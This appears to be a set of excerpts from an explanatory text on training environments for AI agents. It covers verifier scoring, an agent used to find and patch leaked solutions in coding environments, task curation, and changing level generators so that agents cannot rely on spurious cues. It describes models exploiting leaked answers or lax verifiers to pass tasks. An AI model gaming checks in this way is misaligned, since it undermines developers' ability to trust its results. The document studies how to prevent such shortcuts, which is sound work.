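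*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proposes measuring a verifier by the share of correct outputs it accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. If the difference is zero or negative, further training won't improve the model. A positive difference doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a verifier may reject most wrong outputs and still accept a kind that the model can produce on every task.

Developers can repair a faulty environment instead of discarding it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a dedicated agent to search coding environments for leaked solutions and other exploits, fixed what the agent found, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer exploit any environment. Unlike a solve-rate filter, repairing environments keeps hard tasks in the collection.

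*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that curating tasks helps. An agent trained on 3,500 random tasks from an unfiltered collection scored clearly lower on average than one trained on curated tasks. Some of the unfiltered tasks leaked their answers or lacked necessary checks, but others rejected correct solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from shortcuts.

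### Changing the generator

A stricter verifier can't fix ordinary CoinRun levels, because an agent that runs right and avoids the hazards collects the coin. The agent's regret is close to zero on every level, so an adversary has no high-regret levels to find either. The developer has to change what the generator makes, for example by moving the coin in some levels.

A change to the generator can also remove a bias without discarding any tasks, as the repair to PhantomWiki's question sampler did.

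Both repairs required someone to notice the pattern first. Regret-based training doesn't, but it requires levels that break the pattern and a good estimate of the best possible return. The two approaches can be combined, with a developer varying everything that might serve as a cue and an adversary finding which variations the agent handles badly. The closest test of this so far is ACCEL, which succeeded in 13×13 mazes with edits that could create levels that break the pattern.
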